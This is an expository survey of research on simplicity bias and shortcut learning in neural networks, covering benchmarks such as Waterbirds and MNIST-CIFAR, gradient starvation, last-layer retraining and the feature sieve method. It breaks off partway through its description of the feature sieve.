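# Training methods and network designs that push neural networks to learn complex features instead of shortcuts

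## How neural networks come to rely on simple features, and how this is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Ordinary training minimises the average error, or loss, over those examples (papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). Many different functions fit the same examples, and ordinary training tends to find a simple one that relies on whichever predictive feature is easiest to compute from the input. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It probably explains much of why networks work on new data, and also some of their failures.

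*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Each image combines a bird cut from one photo collection with a background from another, showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The bird is the core feature, the one that should determine the label. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A spurious feature is a shortcut if the network tends to use it over the core feature because it is easy to compute.

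A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Group labels, which record the group each example belongs to, cost money, so a lot of later work tries to do without them. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are conflicting examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

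Average accuracy almost completely hides the problem. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on data with the same mix as the training set, but would get every conflicting example wrong. Researchers therefore usually measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that there were enough images of the rare groups to measure this. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average (weighted back to the training proportions) and 60.0% on the worst group.

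So the finished network relied heavily on the background, but not entirely. Early in training it came much closer to using the background alone. After one pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds, but it still got two in five new images of that kind wrong. Much of the later improvement on the training images must therefore have come from memorising particular pictures.

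### Simple does not mean spurious

Whether a feature is core or spurious is a separate question from whether it is simple or complex. The first depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with the same bird images: if the task is to classify habitats, the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious one. Whether a feature is simple or complex depends on how hard it is for the network to compute from the input, so a simple feature can be the right one to use and a complex feature the wrong one.

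*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for distinguishing how easy a feature is to learn from how strongly it correlates with the label. In its experiments, a spurious correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the intended one. One experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, and the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. When the digit was the label, ordinary training scored 50.34% on test images where colour and digit were independent, against 96.41% for a network whose training data had no such correlation. When colour was the label and the digit was the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%, although the correlation was just as strong. Results were similar for images of objects with visual corruptions, where accuracy was 22.72% when the object was the label and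 98.34% when the corruption was.

Nam and colleagues also found a difference in timing. With the harmful pairing, the loss on examples that agreed with the shortcut quickly fell to zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and fell only once the other loss was near zero. With the harmless pairing, the two loss curves looked nearly the same.

Networks sometimes rely on spurious features for reasons other than simplicity bias. The survey cites cases in which networks picked up a spurious feature that was no easier to learn than the core one. Noise in the core feature also makes networks more likely to rely on a spurious one.

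### The MNIST-CIFAR experiment

Most of this literature goes back to an experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made each image by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in the first class showed a zero and a car, and those in the second showed a one and a truck, so either half alone always determined the label. The digit is much simpler than the photograph, but a network that saw only the photographs still reached 95.4% accuracy.

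Shah and colleagues used a randomisation test to find out which half of the image a network uses. They kept the photograph in each test image but replaced the digit with one drawn at random from the test set, so that the digit no longer carried information about the label. If performance falls to chance, the network depended on the digit. Randomising the photographs instead tests whether the network depended on them. Shah and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), where 1.0 means that the network ranks the two classes perfectly and 0.5 is guessing.

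The experiment used four well-known image networks. Scrambling the digits lowered the AUC from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.53, while scrambling the photographs left it at 1.00. The raw output scores also hardly changed when the photographs were scrambled. This is a stronger result than unchanged predictions, because it means that replacing a car with a truck did not even reduce the network's confidence. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same outcome.

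To define "simple" more precisely, Shah and colleagues used artificial data in which every input coordinate is a feature of known complexity, measured by the number of cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes. A linear coordinate needs one cut. A "5-slab" coordinate, where the classes alternate in five bands, needs four, and a 7-slab needs six. Networks trained on one linear coordinate and many slab coordinates used only the linear one, even when there were 249 slab coordinates. When the simplest coordinate was a 5-slab and the others were 7-slabs, the networks used the 5-slab, so they prefer the simplest feature available even when it isn't linear.

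The digit alone is enough to classify every MNIST-CIFAR training image correctly, so the loss does not reward learning a second feature. Shah and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by adding noise to the linear coordinate so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab coordinate still allowed 100%. The networks again used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the noisy examples instead of learning a 7-slab feature that would have classified them correctly. Searching 180 combinations of training settings for each network did not help.

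The usual remedies failed too, though the evidence is thicker for some than for others.

- Width: networks with 2,000 hidden units behaved like those with 100.
- More data: Shah and colleagues did not sweep the size of the training set. They chose sets large enough that the same networks learned the complex features to full accuracy once the simple one was gone, so a shortage of examples cannot be the explanation.
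- Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks: with a linear coordinate so noisy that 75% was its ceiling, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member had learned the same feature and made the same mistakes. Where all features were equally simple, the members picked different ones, and an ensemble of ten gained about 20 points. These tests used artificial data only.
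- Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered on purpose to cause errors: on MNIST-CIFAR it raised accuracy under attack from about zero to 98% or more, and Shah and colleagues report that the photograph still played no part. The column of figures behind that last claim looks mislabelled, as it contradicts their other tables. Their artificial data support the claim more cleanly. There, networks withstood small attacks by combining several simple features, and under larger attacks training broke down altogether.

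Changing the optimiser or the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) made no difference on the artificial data, nor did dropout or weight penalties. Starting from weights that already computed the slab features helped somewhat. After training with the linear coordinate present, the network kept using the slab features to a degree, though it also learned to use the linear one. This suggests that the order in which a network learns features matters.

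All of this rests on data in which somebody glued the features together and so knows where to cut. Ordinary photographs have no such seam. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found a way round it. They look for a projection $P$ onto a small number of directions in the input space, with $P_\perp$ the projection onto everything that remains, such that for any two inputs

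$$f(Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}) \approx f(x^{(1)}).$$

In other words, the output hardly changes when the few chosen directions are kept from the first input and all the rest are taken from the second. This would not be a problem if the rest contained nothing useful, so a second condition requires that a fresh network, given only $P_\perp x$, reach high accuracy. Networks with one hidden layer met both conditions on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small set of everyday photographs, and there is also a proof for this shallow kind of network. The method shows that a network relies on a narrow part of its input, but not whether that part is the bird or the background.

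### Reading a feature out of a layer

Scrambling measures which features a network uses, but the standard way to measure which features it represents is decodability, the accuracy with which a linear classifier can predict a feature from the activity of a frozen layer. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze networks trained on tasks such as naming an object's colour and recorded one layer's activity for many images. They then trained a separate linear classifier on that activity to predict the object's shape, which the network itself never had to report.

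A feature can be decoded from a network that doesn't use it to make predictions. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly, and shape and texture well above chance, from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet (an older image network), even though its weights were random and its predictions worthless. A decodability score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an untrained network. By that comparison, training made the feature needed for the task easier to decode and the others harder, though still possible, to decode. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained network's layers, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training.

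To directly compare the features networks represent with the features they use, Hermann and Lampinen built inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature that one linear layer can extract, and half carried a hard one, a parity computation that needs several layers. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. They measured how much the networks used each feature much as Shah and colleagues did, by testing on data where the other feature was uninformative. When the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was the better predictor.

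The easy feature could be decoded from the last hidden layer with fairly high accuracy even when it was unrelated to the label and the network did not use it for prediction. The hard feature could be decoded only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did not recover it much better than linear ones. Decodability is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a simple feature. It may be better evidence for complex features, at least in a small network of this kind, but it still does not prove use, because the output layer can give no weight to a feature that is decodable from the last hidden layer.

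### The recurring test sets

Six datasets come up again and again in attempts to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

- MNIST-CIFAR is the digit-and-photograph set of Shah and colleagues. The digit is the simple feature, the photograph the complex one, and the training data contain no conflicting examples at all.
- Colored MNIST exists in two versions that people sometimes treat as one. In the original by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the classes are the digits 0–4 and 5–9, the colours are red and green, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, and 10% of the time at test, figures that *Fishr* (2021) sets out. The shape of the digit can give 75% at best. Colour is thus the better predictor in training as well as the simpler one, and a network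 that picks it is doing exactly what the loss asks for. In the version that Nam and colleagues used, the label is the digit itself, and colour matches it in 95% to 99.5% of training images. At 99.5%, ordinary training scores 35.34% on test images where colour is uninformative. Failure there is much better evidence of simplicity bias.
- Waterbirds is still in regular use, together with CelebA, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which also tests on a version with corrected labels.
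- CelebA hair colour, also from Sagawa and colleagues, asks whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond or dark-haired. Gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, and ordinary training gets 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.
- CivilComments is the text benchmark: is an online comment toxic? The spurious feature is a mention of one of eight demographic identities. *WILDS* (2020) scores models on the worst of these overlapping groups. Many later papers use the coarser version that *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes, with four groups that record only whether a comment mentions any such identity. The two scores are not comparable.
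- BAR (biased action recognition) consists of photographs of six actions, such as climbing, diving and fishing, whose usual setting gives them away. Nam and colleagues assembled it because the field lacked realistic tests. With 1% conflicting examples in training, ordinary training averages 68.0% in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), from 48% on throwing to 85% on racing.

### Why simplicity bias also helps

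A large network can fit a training set even when its labels are random, so a good fit cannot by itself explain why networks do well on new examples. Countless functions fit the training data equally well, and most of them would be useless on other data. A leading explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions, which are less able to fit the accidents of one particular sample. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, call this bias a key factor in generalisation. They trace it to the design of the network, especially its activation functions, and say that gradient descent reinforces it. Shah and colleagues started from the same literature but objected that it had described only the benefits of the bias.

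Chang and colleagues also varied the strength of the bias in CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They smoothed the activation functions in some models and rescaled a normalisation step in others. To measure the bias, they calculated how much more strongly the output responds to broad, gradual variation in an image than to fine detail. In one CLIP model, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, which indicates a stronger bias. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger bias did better on data from a different distribution than the training data. Models with a weaker bias held up better against direct adversarial attacks.

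The second result fits what Shah and colleagues argued, but the first does not, because they had also blamed the bias for poor accuracy out of distribution. The evidence from Chang and colleagues is correlational, and both of their adjustments may change more about a network than its bias toward simple functions. Still, both findings can probably be true. Shah and colleagues planted a simple feature in their data and then broke its link to the label at test time. Chang and colleagues used data with no planted shortcut, including photographs from wildlife cameras, and in those data the simple features may often have been the right ones to learn. A method that weakens the bias everywhere should therefore raise accuracy where the simple feature is spurious and lower it where the feature is core, and the training data alone are often not enough to tell which case applies.

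## Whether ordinary training learns the complex feature anyway

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the complex feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight in the output. Fixing the first problem requires changing how the inner layers train. Refitting the last layer, which takes minutes, is enough to fix the second, so elaborate training methods are hard to justify in that case. There is good evidence that both problems occur, though it comes from different kinds of data.

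### A shortcut that hides an XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a case where the shortcut does keep the network from learning the complex feature. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which sets the label $y = -x_1x_2$ to +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The shortcut is the third number, $x_3$, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples (the conflicting examples). The other $d-3$ numbers are noise. The network has one layer of hidden units, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

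A short calculation shows why training finds $x_3$ first. Since $x_1^2 = 1$ and $x_2$ is equally often +1 and −1,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 y] = -\mathbb{E}[x_1^2 x_2] = -\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_3 y] = (1-\lambda) - \lambda = 1 - 2\lambda.$$

Like $x_1$, $x_2$ has zero correlation with the label, and the two are informative only together. In contrast, $x_3$ alone has a correlation of 0.8 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Early in training the weights are tiny, and the gradient on a unit's weight for $x_3$ is proportional to about half that correlation, $\tfrac12 - \lambda$, because the unit is active on about half of the examples. The XOR contributes to the gradient only on examples where $x_1$ and $x_2$ switch a unit from inactive to active. With small weights spread over $d$ input coordinates, that happens on the order of once in $\sqrt d$ examples.

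Training then goes through three phases, whose lengths depend on the learning rate $\eta$.

- Phase Ia is very short, on the order of $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps. Every unit starts with a random weight on $x_3$ and a random output weight. In this phase the signs of the two come to match, and from then on each makes the other grow.
- Phase Ib takes on the order of $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. The weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a constant factor per step, but from a much smaller start, so they hardly move. At the end of this phase the network's prediction is simply $x_3$ on nearly all inputs.
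- Phase II takes up most of training. The weights on $x_3$ keep growing, more and more slowly, and the XOR weights stay suppressed.

The behaviour in phase II depends on a balance between the agreeing and the conflicting examples. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on agreeing examples, meaning how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. Conflicting examples then have a margin of about $-\gamma$, because the network gets them wrong with equal confidence. With $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the change in a weight $w_3$ on the shortcut at each step is roughly

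$$\Delta w_3 \approx \eta\, w_3\big[(1-\lambda)(1-\psi(\gamma)) - \lambda\,\psi(\gamma)\big] = \eta\, w_3\,\big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\gamma)\big).$$

The first term in the square brackets is the upward push from agreeing examples, which shrinks as the network fits them. The second is the downward push from conflicting examples. If conflicting examples are rare enough, the sum stays positive throughout. Meanwhile, two things hinder learning the XOR. The agreeing examples, which are nearly all of the data, contribute hardly any gradient, and the large weight on $x_3$ now determines whether a unit is active, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ can rarely change that.

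The theorem applies when $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows. After about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, with high probability, accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on agreeing examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on conflicting ones, for a large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, accuracy therefore tends to 1 on agreeing examples and 0 on conflicting ones. Roughly the same amount of training is enough to learn the XOR when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning it.

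Only phase II needs the condition on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ stays constant, the upward and downward pushes cancel once the margin reaches $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, about 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The margin can overshoot that value, after which the weights on $x_3$ shrink and the XOR can grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully prove this case, but their simulations with $d = 100$ support it. When $\lambda$ was large enough, several hidden units learned the XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both agreeing and conflicting examples perfectly. Those units had small weights on $x_3$ and the others had large ones, so the network had split into two subnetworks and never fully unlearned the shortcut.

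They also worked out an idealised version with a single hidden unit. If the XOR weight starts at a small value $w_0$, it overtakes the shortcut weight at time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},$$

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For $w_0 = 0.001$ this gives about 18 when 10% of examples conflict, 84 when 1% do and 570 when 0.1% do. In this idealisation the XOR always wins in the end, but each tenfold cut in conflicting examples makes the wait five to seven times longer. The theorem is about a fixed training budget, and it leaves open what happens afterwards.

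Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had found much the same in experiments with a wider range of features. Their features included parity functions, which multiply several ±1 inputs (XOR is the parity of two inputs, up to a sign), and "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step at a time. The core feature always determined the label, and the shortcut was usually a function of the same kind on fewer inputs. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples, a small network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

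Shortcuts did slow the learning of the core feature, though. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature had some effect. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues also saw the hidden units split into two groups, and the group that had learned the shortcut kept it after the other had learned the core feature.

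Both studies draw new examples at every step, whereas real training sets are fixed. A network can memorise the few conflicting examples in a fixed set, as it does on Waterbirds, and those examples then no longer push it towards the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that the delay lowers accuracy when data are limited. A network is therefore probably less likely to learn the core feature eventually from a photograph collection with 56 waterbirds on land than from an endless stream of artificial inputs.

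Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, proved a related result for a small convolutional network, the kind of network common in image recognition. Each input contains one patch with the core pattern, at strength $\beta_c$, and one with the spurious pattern, at strength $\beta_s$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples agree with the shortcut, the network learns the spurious pattern first and rapidly whenever

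$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1).$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the same correlation as $1 - 2\lambda$ in the XOR case. At 95% agreement, the proportion in Waterbirds, it equals 0.9, so the network learns the spurious pattern first even if that pattern is just 4% stronger than the core one. By the time it has done so, its weights on the core pattern have barely moved from their random starting values. This theorem, too, is about the early part of training. Balanced data removes the effect, which is why the paper's method starts from a balanced subset and adds the rest gradually.

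### Gradient starvation

The suppression in phase II is an instance of a more general effect that Pezeshki and colleagues described in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), before either theorem. It comes from cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. An example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 when the network is undecided ($m = 0$) and 0.007 when $m = 5$. Once the network has used one feature to classify an example confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so it does little to help the network learn the example's other features.

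Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest example uses points on a plane in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight penalties, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

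To define the effect, they used an approximation for very wide networks in which the output is a linear function of the weights. In this setting the training data determine a set of features, each with a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has some response $z_j^*$ to each. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature $j$. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the two are slightly mixed across the examples. These features are directions in a mathematical decomposition, and nothing guarantees that one of them is "colour" and another "shape". The result explains why one feature can hold another back. It doesn't show that the weaker feature ends up with no representation at all.

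The remedy they derived, spectral decoupling, is a small change to the loss. In place of the usual penalty on large weights, it penalises large outputs. For outputs $\hat y_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i \hat y_i}\big) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Very confident outputs are now costly, so each example settles at a moderate margin, where it still contributes some gradient. In the wide-network analysis, the amount each example contributes no longer depends on the other examples, so a strong feature can't switch off the learning of a weak one.

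On the original version of Colored MNIST, where colour misleads at test time, ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data, as is usual for this benchmark, and treat the result only as a sign that the method can control which features a network learns.

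A more informative follow-up test used images with the digits removed and only the colour left. The network trained the ordinary way and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both still predicted from colour. A method that ignores colour scored 49.6%. Spectral decoupling left the shortcut in place but made the network far less confident about colour, and when the digit was there too, the network usually predicted from its shape.

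On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This result required a modified penalty that pulls the outputs towards a target value, with the target and strength tuned separately for each class. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting for how rare blond hair is in the data rather than from learning new features.

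### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but doesn't use it, refitting the last layer should be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a procedure called deep feature reweighting.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the full training set, shortcut included.
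2. Throw away the last layer, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of the features below it, and freeze all the other layers.
3. Build a small balanced dataset from held-out validation data. Keep every example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and record the features.
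5. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this on ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of that penalty. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially on all three usual benchmarks. Scores for ordinary training vary somewhat between sets of runs, so the table gives two baselines.

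| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training, runs by Deng and colleagues | Ordinary training, runs by Kirichenko and colleagues | Last layer retrained on balanced validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0 | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 45.0 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.2 | 55.6 | 70.1 |

These scores are close to those of group DRO, a method from the Waterbirds paper that minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the whole training set. Group DRO scored 91.4%, 88.9% and 69.9% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Retraining lowers average accuracy by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA and five on CivilComments.

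The comparison with ordinary training is not quite fair, because only retraining uses group labels on the validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every competing method uses those labels to choose its settings, and could just as well use them to fit the last layer. The choice of retraining data also matters. With balanced examples taken from the training set, retraining reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, but only 58.0% on CivilComments, no better than ordinary training. A likely reason is that when a network has memorised its training examples, its features for them can differ from its features for new examples.

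Still, a linear layer can only reweight the features it receives, so the frozen layers must already have contained information about the bird. Another test by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this without retraining. For networks trained on ordinary Waterbirds images, replacing the background of each test image with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network whose training set contained no conflicting examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the same grey images, so learning the shortcut had hardly harmed the other networks' ability to recognise birds.

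*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, tested whether specialised training methods produce better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8% before retraining. After last-layer retraining, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no method they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of what group DRO adds is therefore in the last layer. On nearly every dataset, retraining also failed to improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

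Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) more recently reached a similar conclusion without fitting any weights. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, they split the activity of a late layer in trained image classifiers into a small number of components. To find the components that carry a shortcut, they calculated how the activity would have to change to correct each misclassified image. They suspected components that had to be added for missed members of a class and removed for images wrongly assigned to it. Suppressing these components, which required class labels but no group labels, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The remaining activity was enough to classify many more of the conflicting images correctly. On CelebA, however, the suspected components matched the gender annotation only weakly, so it is less clear what the method removed there.

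### Many copies of the simple feature

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) proposed that even when a network has learned the complex feature, the last layer gives it little weight because the network holds many copies of the simple feature and few of the complex one. They trained a small network to tell ones from fives, with colour (red or green) as the shortcut, and examined the 32 features that feed into the last layer. Of these, 26 were almost perfectly correlated with colour and only 4 with shape, even though shape was the better predictor of the label.

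The copies matter because, among last layers that all fit the data, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes with the smallest weights. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, predict the label equally well. With one copy of each, the maximum-margin solution gives both a weight of 1. With $d$ copies of $x_1$ and one of $x_2$, every copy gets a weight of $2/(d+1)$, so $x_1$ has a total weight of $2d/(d+1)$. For five copies, that is 1.67 for $x_1$ against 0.33 for $x_2$. If the relation between $x_1$ and the label changes at test time, the output still follows $x_1$.

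Their remedy, feature reconstruction, adds a term to the loss that makes it possible to recover the features from the output:

$$\big\lVert f(x) - T\big(W^\top f(x)\big)\big\rVert,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features, $W$ the weights of the last layer and $T$ a second mapping that the method trains alongside it. An output that reflects only colour says little about shape, and so reconstructs the shape features badly. In the theoretical analysis, the norm counts only the largest error, so 26 copies of colour matter no more than one, and the optimal last layer gives the copied feature and the single one equal total weight.

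The method begins with ordinary training. Next, it freezes the features and retrains the last layer with the extra term, then freezes the last layer and refines the features. The order matters because if everything trained together from the start, the network could satisfy the extra term by making all its features copies of a single simple one, which would be trivial to reconstruct.

Unlike last-layer retraining, this needs neither group labels nor balanced data. On the red-and-green digits, though, retraining the last layer with the extra term raised accuracy only from 59.1% to 64.9% on test images with random colours, and the output still correlated more strongly with colour than with shape. *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, the version published in 2023, reports gains of up to 15 points from the full method on other partly artificial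 datasets. Weighting every feature equally is only a guess about which features will remain predictive on new data. Balanced examples contain information about which feature to trust, which probably explains why they help so much more.

### Correlation strength and pretraining

The strength of the correlation explains much of the apparent conflict between the two cases. Kirichenko and colleagues returned to MNIST-CIFAR and added two easier variants, which replace the car or truck in the lower half of the image with a second digit or a piece of clothing. They trained a small image network from random weights, and when the upper digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Yet a linear classifier could still identify the second digit or the clothing from the network's frozen features with high accuracy, and it did poorly only on the cars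 and trucks.

When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the images, the linear classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets, including MNIST-CIFAR. So a network can predict from the digit alone and still represent the lower half, unless the correlation is perfect and the gap in complexity is very large. Even untrained networks allow some decoding, so a high score could be misleading, but Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline and concluded that the network had in fact learned about the lower half. The feature sieve experiments later measured decodability layer by layer.

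Correlation strength can't be the whole explanation, because the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the slab features even when the linear coordinate gave the right label for only 95% of examples. The networks may still have represented the slabs to some degree without using them. Memorising most of the exceptions would also have removed the pressure to learn a better feature.

Pretraining is the other large difference. The theorems concern networks that start from small random weights, whereas the networks in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and could recognise many kinds of object before they saw the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet and fitting just its last layer to balanced validation data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%,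 against 92.9% when the network had also trained on the Waterbirds images. A larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird types, scored 94% without training on the Waterbirds images and 94.3% with it.

High scores after retraining on Waterbirds therefore show that a shortcut doesn't destroy features the network already had. They are weak evidence that a network would learn those features from data containing the shortcut, and networks that started from random weights did not reach competitive scores on Waterbirds. On CelebA, starting from random rather than pretrained weights made much less difference, so networks seem to learn a good deal about hair colour from ordinary training alone, despite its correlation with gender.

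Methods that push networks towards complex features can therefore help most where conflicting examples are very rare or absent and no pretrained network already has the feature. They may also help where nobody knows which groups to balance, though the network might then need only a better last layer. Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any training method produces substantially better features than ordinary training when both start from the same network. Testing this would require retraining the last layer of each network on the same balanced data and comparing the networks again. If a method's advantage disappears in that comparison, the method changed which features the network uses rather than which ones it learned.

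## The feature sieve: an auxiliary network that erases what is easy to predict from

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to change which features a network learns by removing the simple ones during training. A second, smaller network is trained to predict the label from one of the main network's early or middle layers. If it succeeds, the label must be fairly easy to compute from the input, because few layers have processed the input by then. The method then trains the main network's early layers to make that prediction fail, so that the later layers have to use other features.

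The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which Tiwari and Shenoy take from Hermann and Lampinen, is that simple features appear early in training and in the network's early layers. The second is that simple features, once present in every later layer, keep complex features from forming.

### How the sieve works

Let $M_d$ be the part of the main network up to the layer where the auxiliary network $A$ is attached. Training alternates between two steps.

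1. Identify. Both networks train on the true labels. The main network minimises its usual loss, and $A$ minimises its own loss on the features it receives from $M_d$. The gradient from $A$ stops at the point of attachment. Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, explain that $A$ would otherwise create or strengthen simple features in the main network, when its job is only to find those already there.
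2. Erase. Once every $\mathcal{F}$ batches, training adds a forgetting loss. Only $M_d$ changes in response to it, while $A$ and the upper layers of the main network stay frozen.

If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to class $k$ out of $n$ classes, the forgetting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k(x), \qquad p(x) = A(M_d(x)).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the output of $A$ and a uniform distribution. It is lowest when every class gets probability $1/n$. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 when $A$ gives each class a probability of 50% and 2.31 when it gives either class 99%. The formula leaves out the true label because training $M_d$ to make $A$ answer wrongly would erase nothing. In a two-class task, if $A$ is always wrong, flipping its answers recovers the label.

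The erasure must not remove all information about the label, because the upper layers receive the input only through $M_d$ and couldn't classify anything without that information. The sieve can work only if $M_d$ keeps some of it in a form that the upper layers can use and $A$ cannot. Because $A$ resumes training after each erasure, it can soon learn to use a simple feature that $M_d$ has merely encoded differently.

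Four settings control what the sieve removes. Tiwari and Shenoy used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network made up of four modules.

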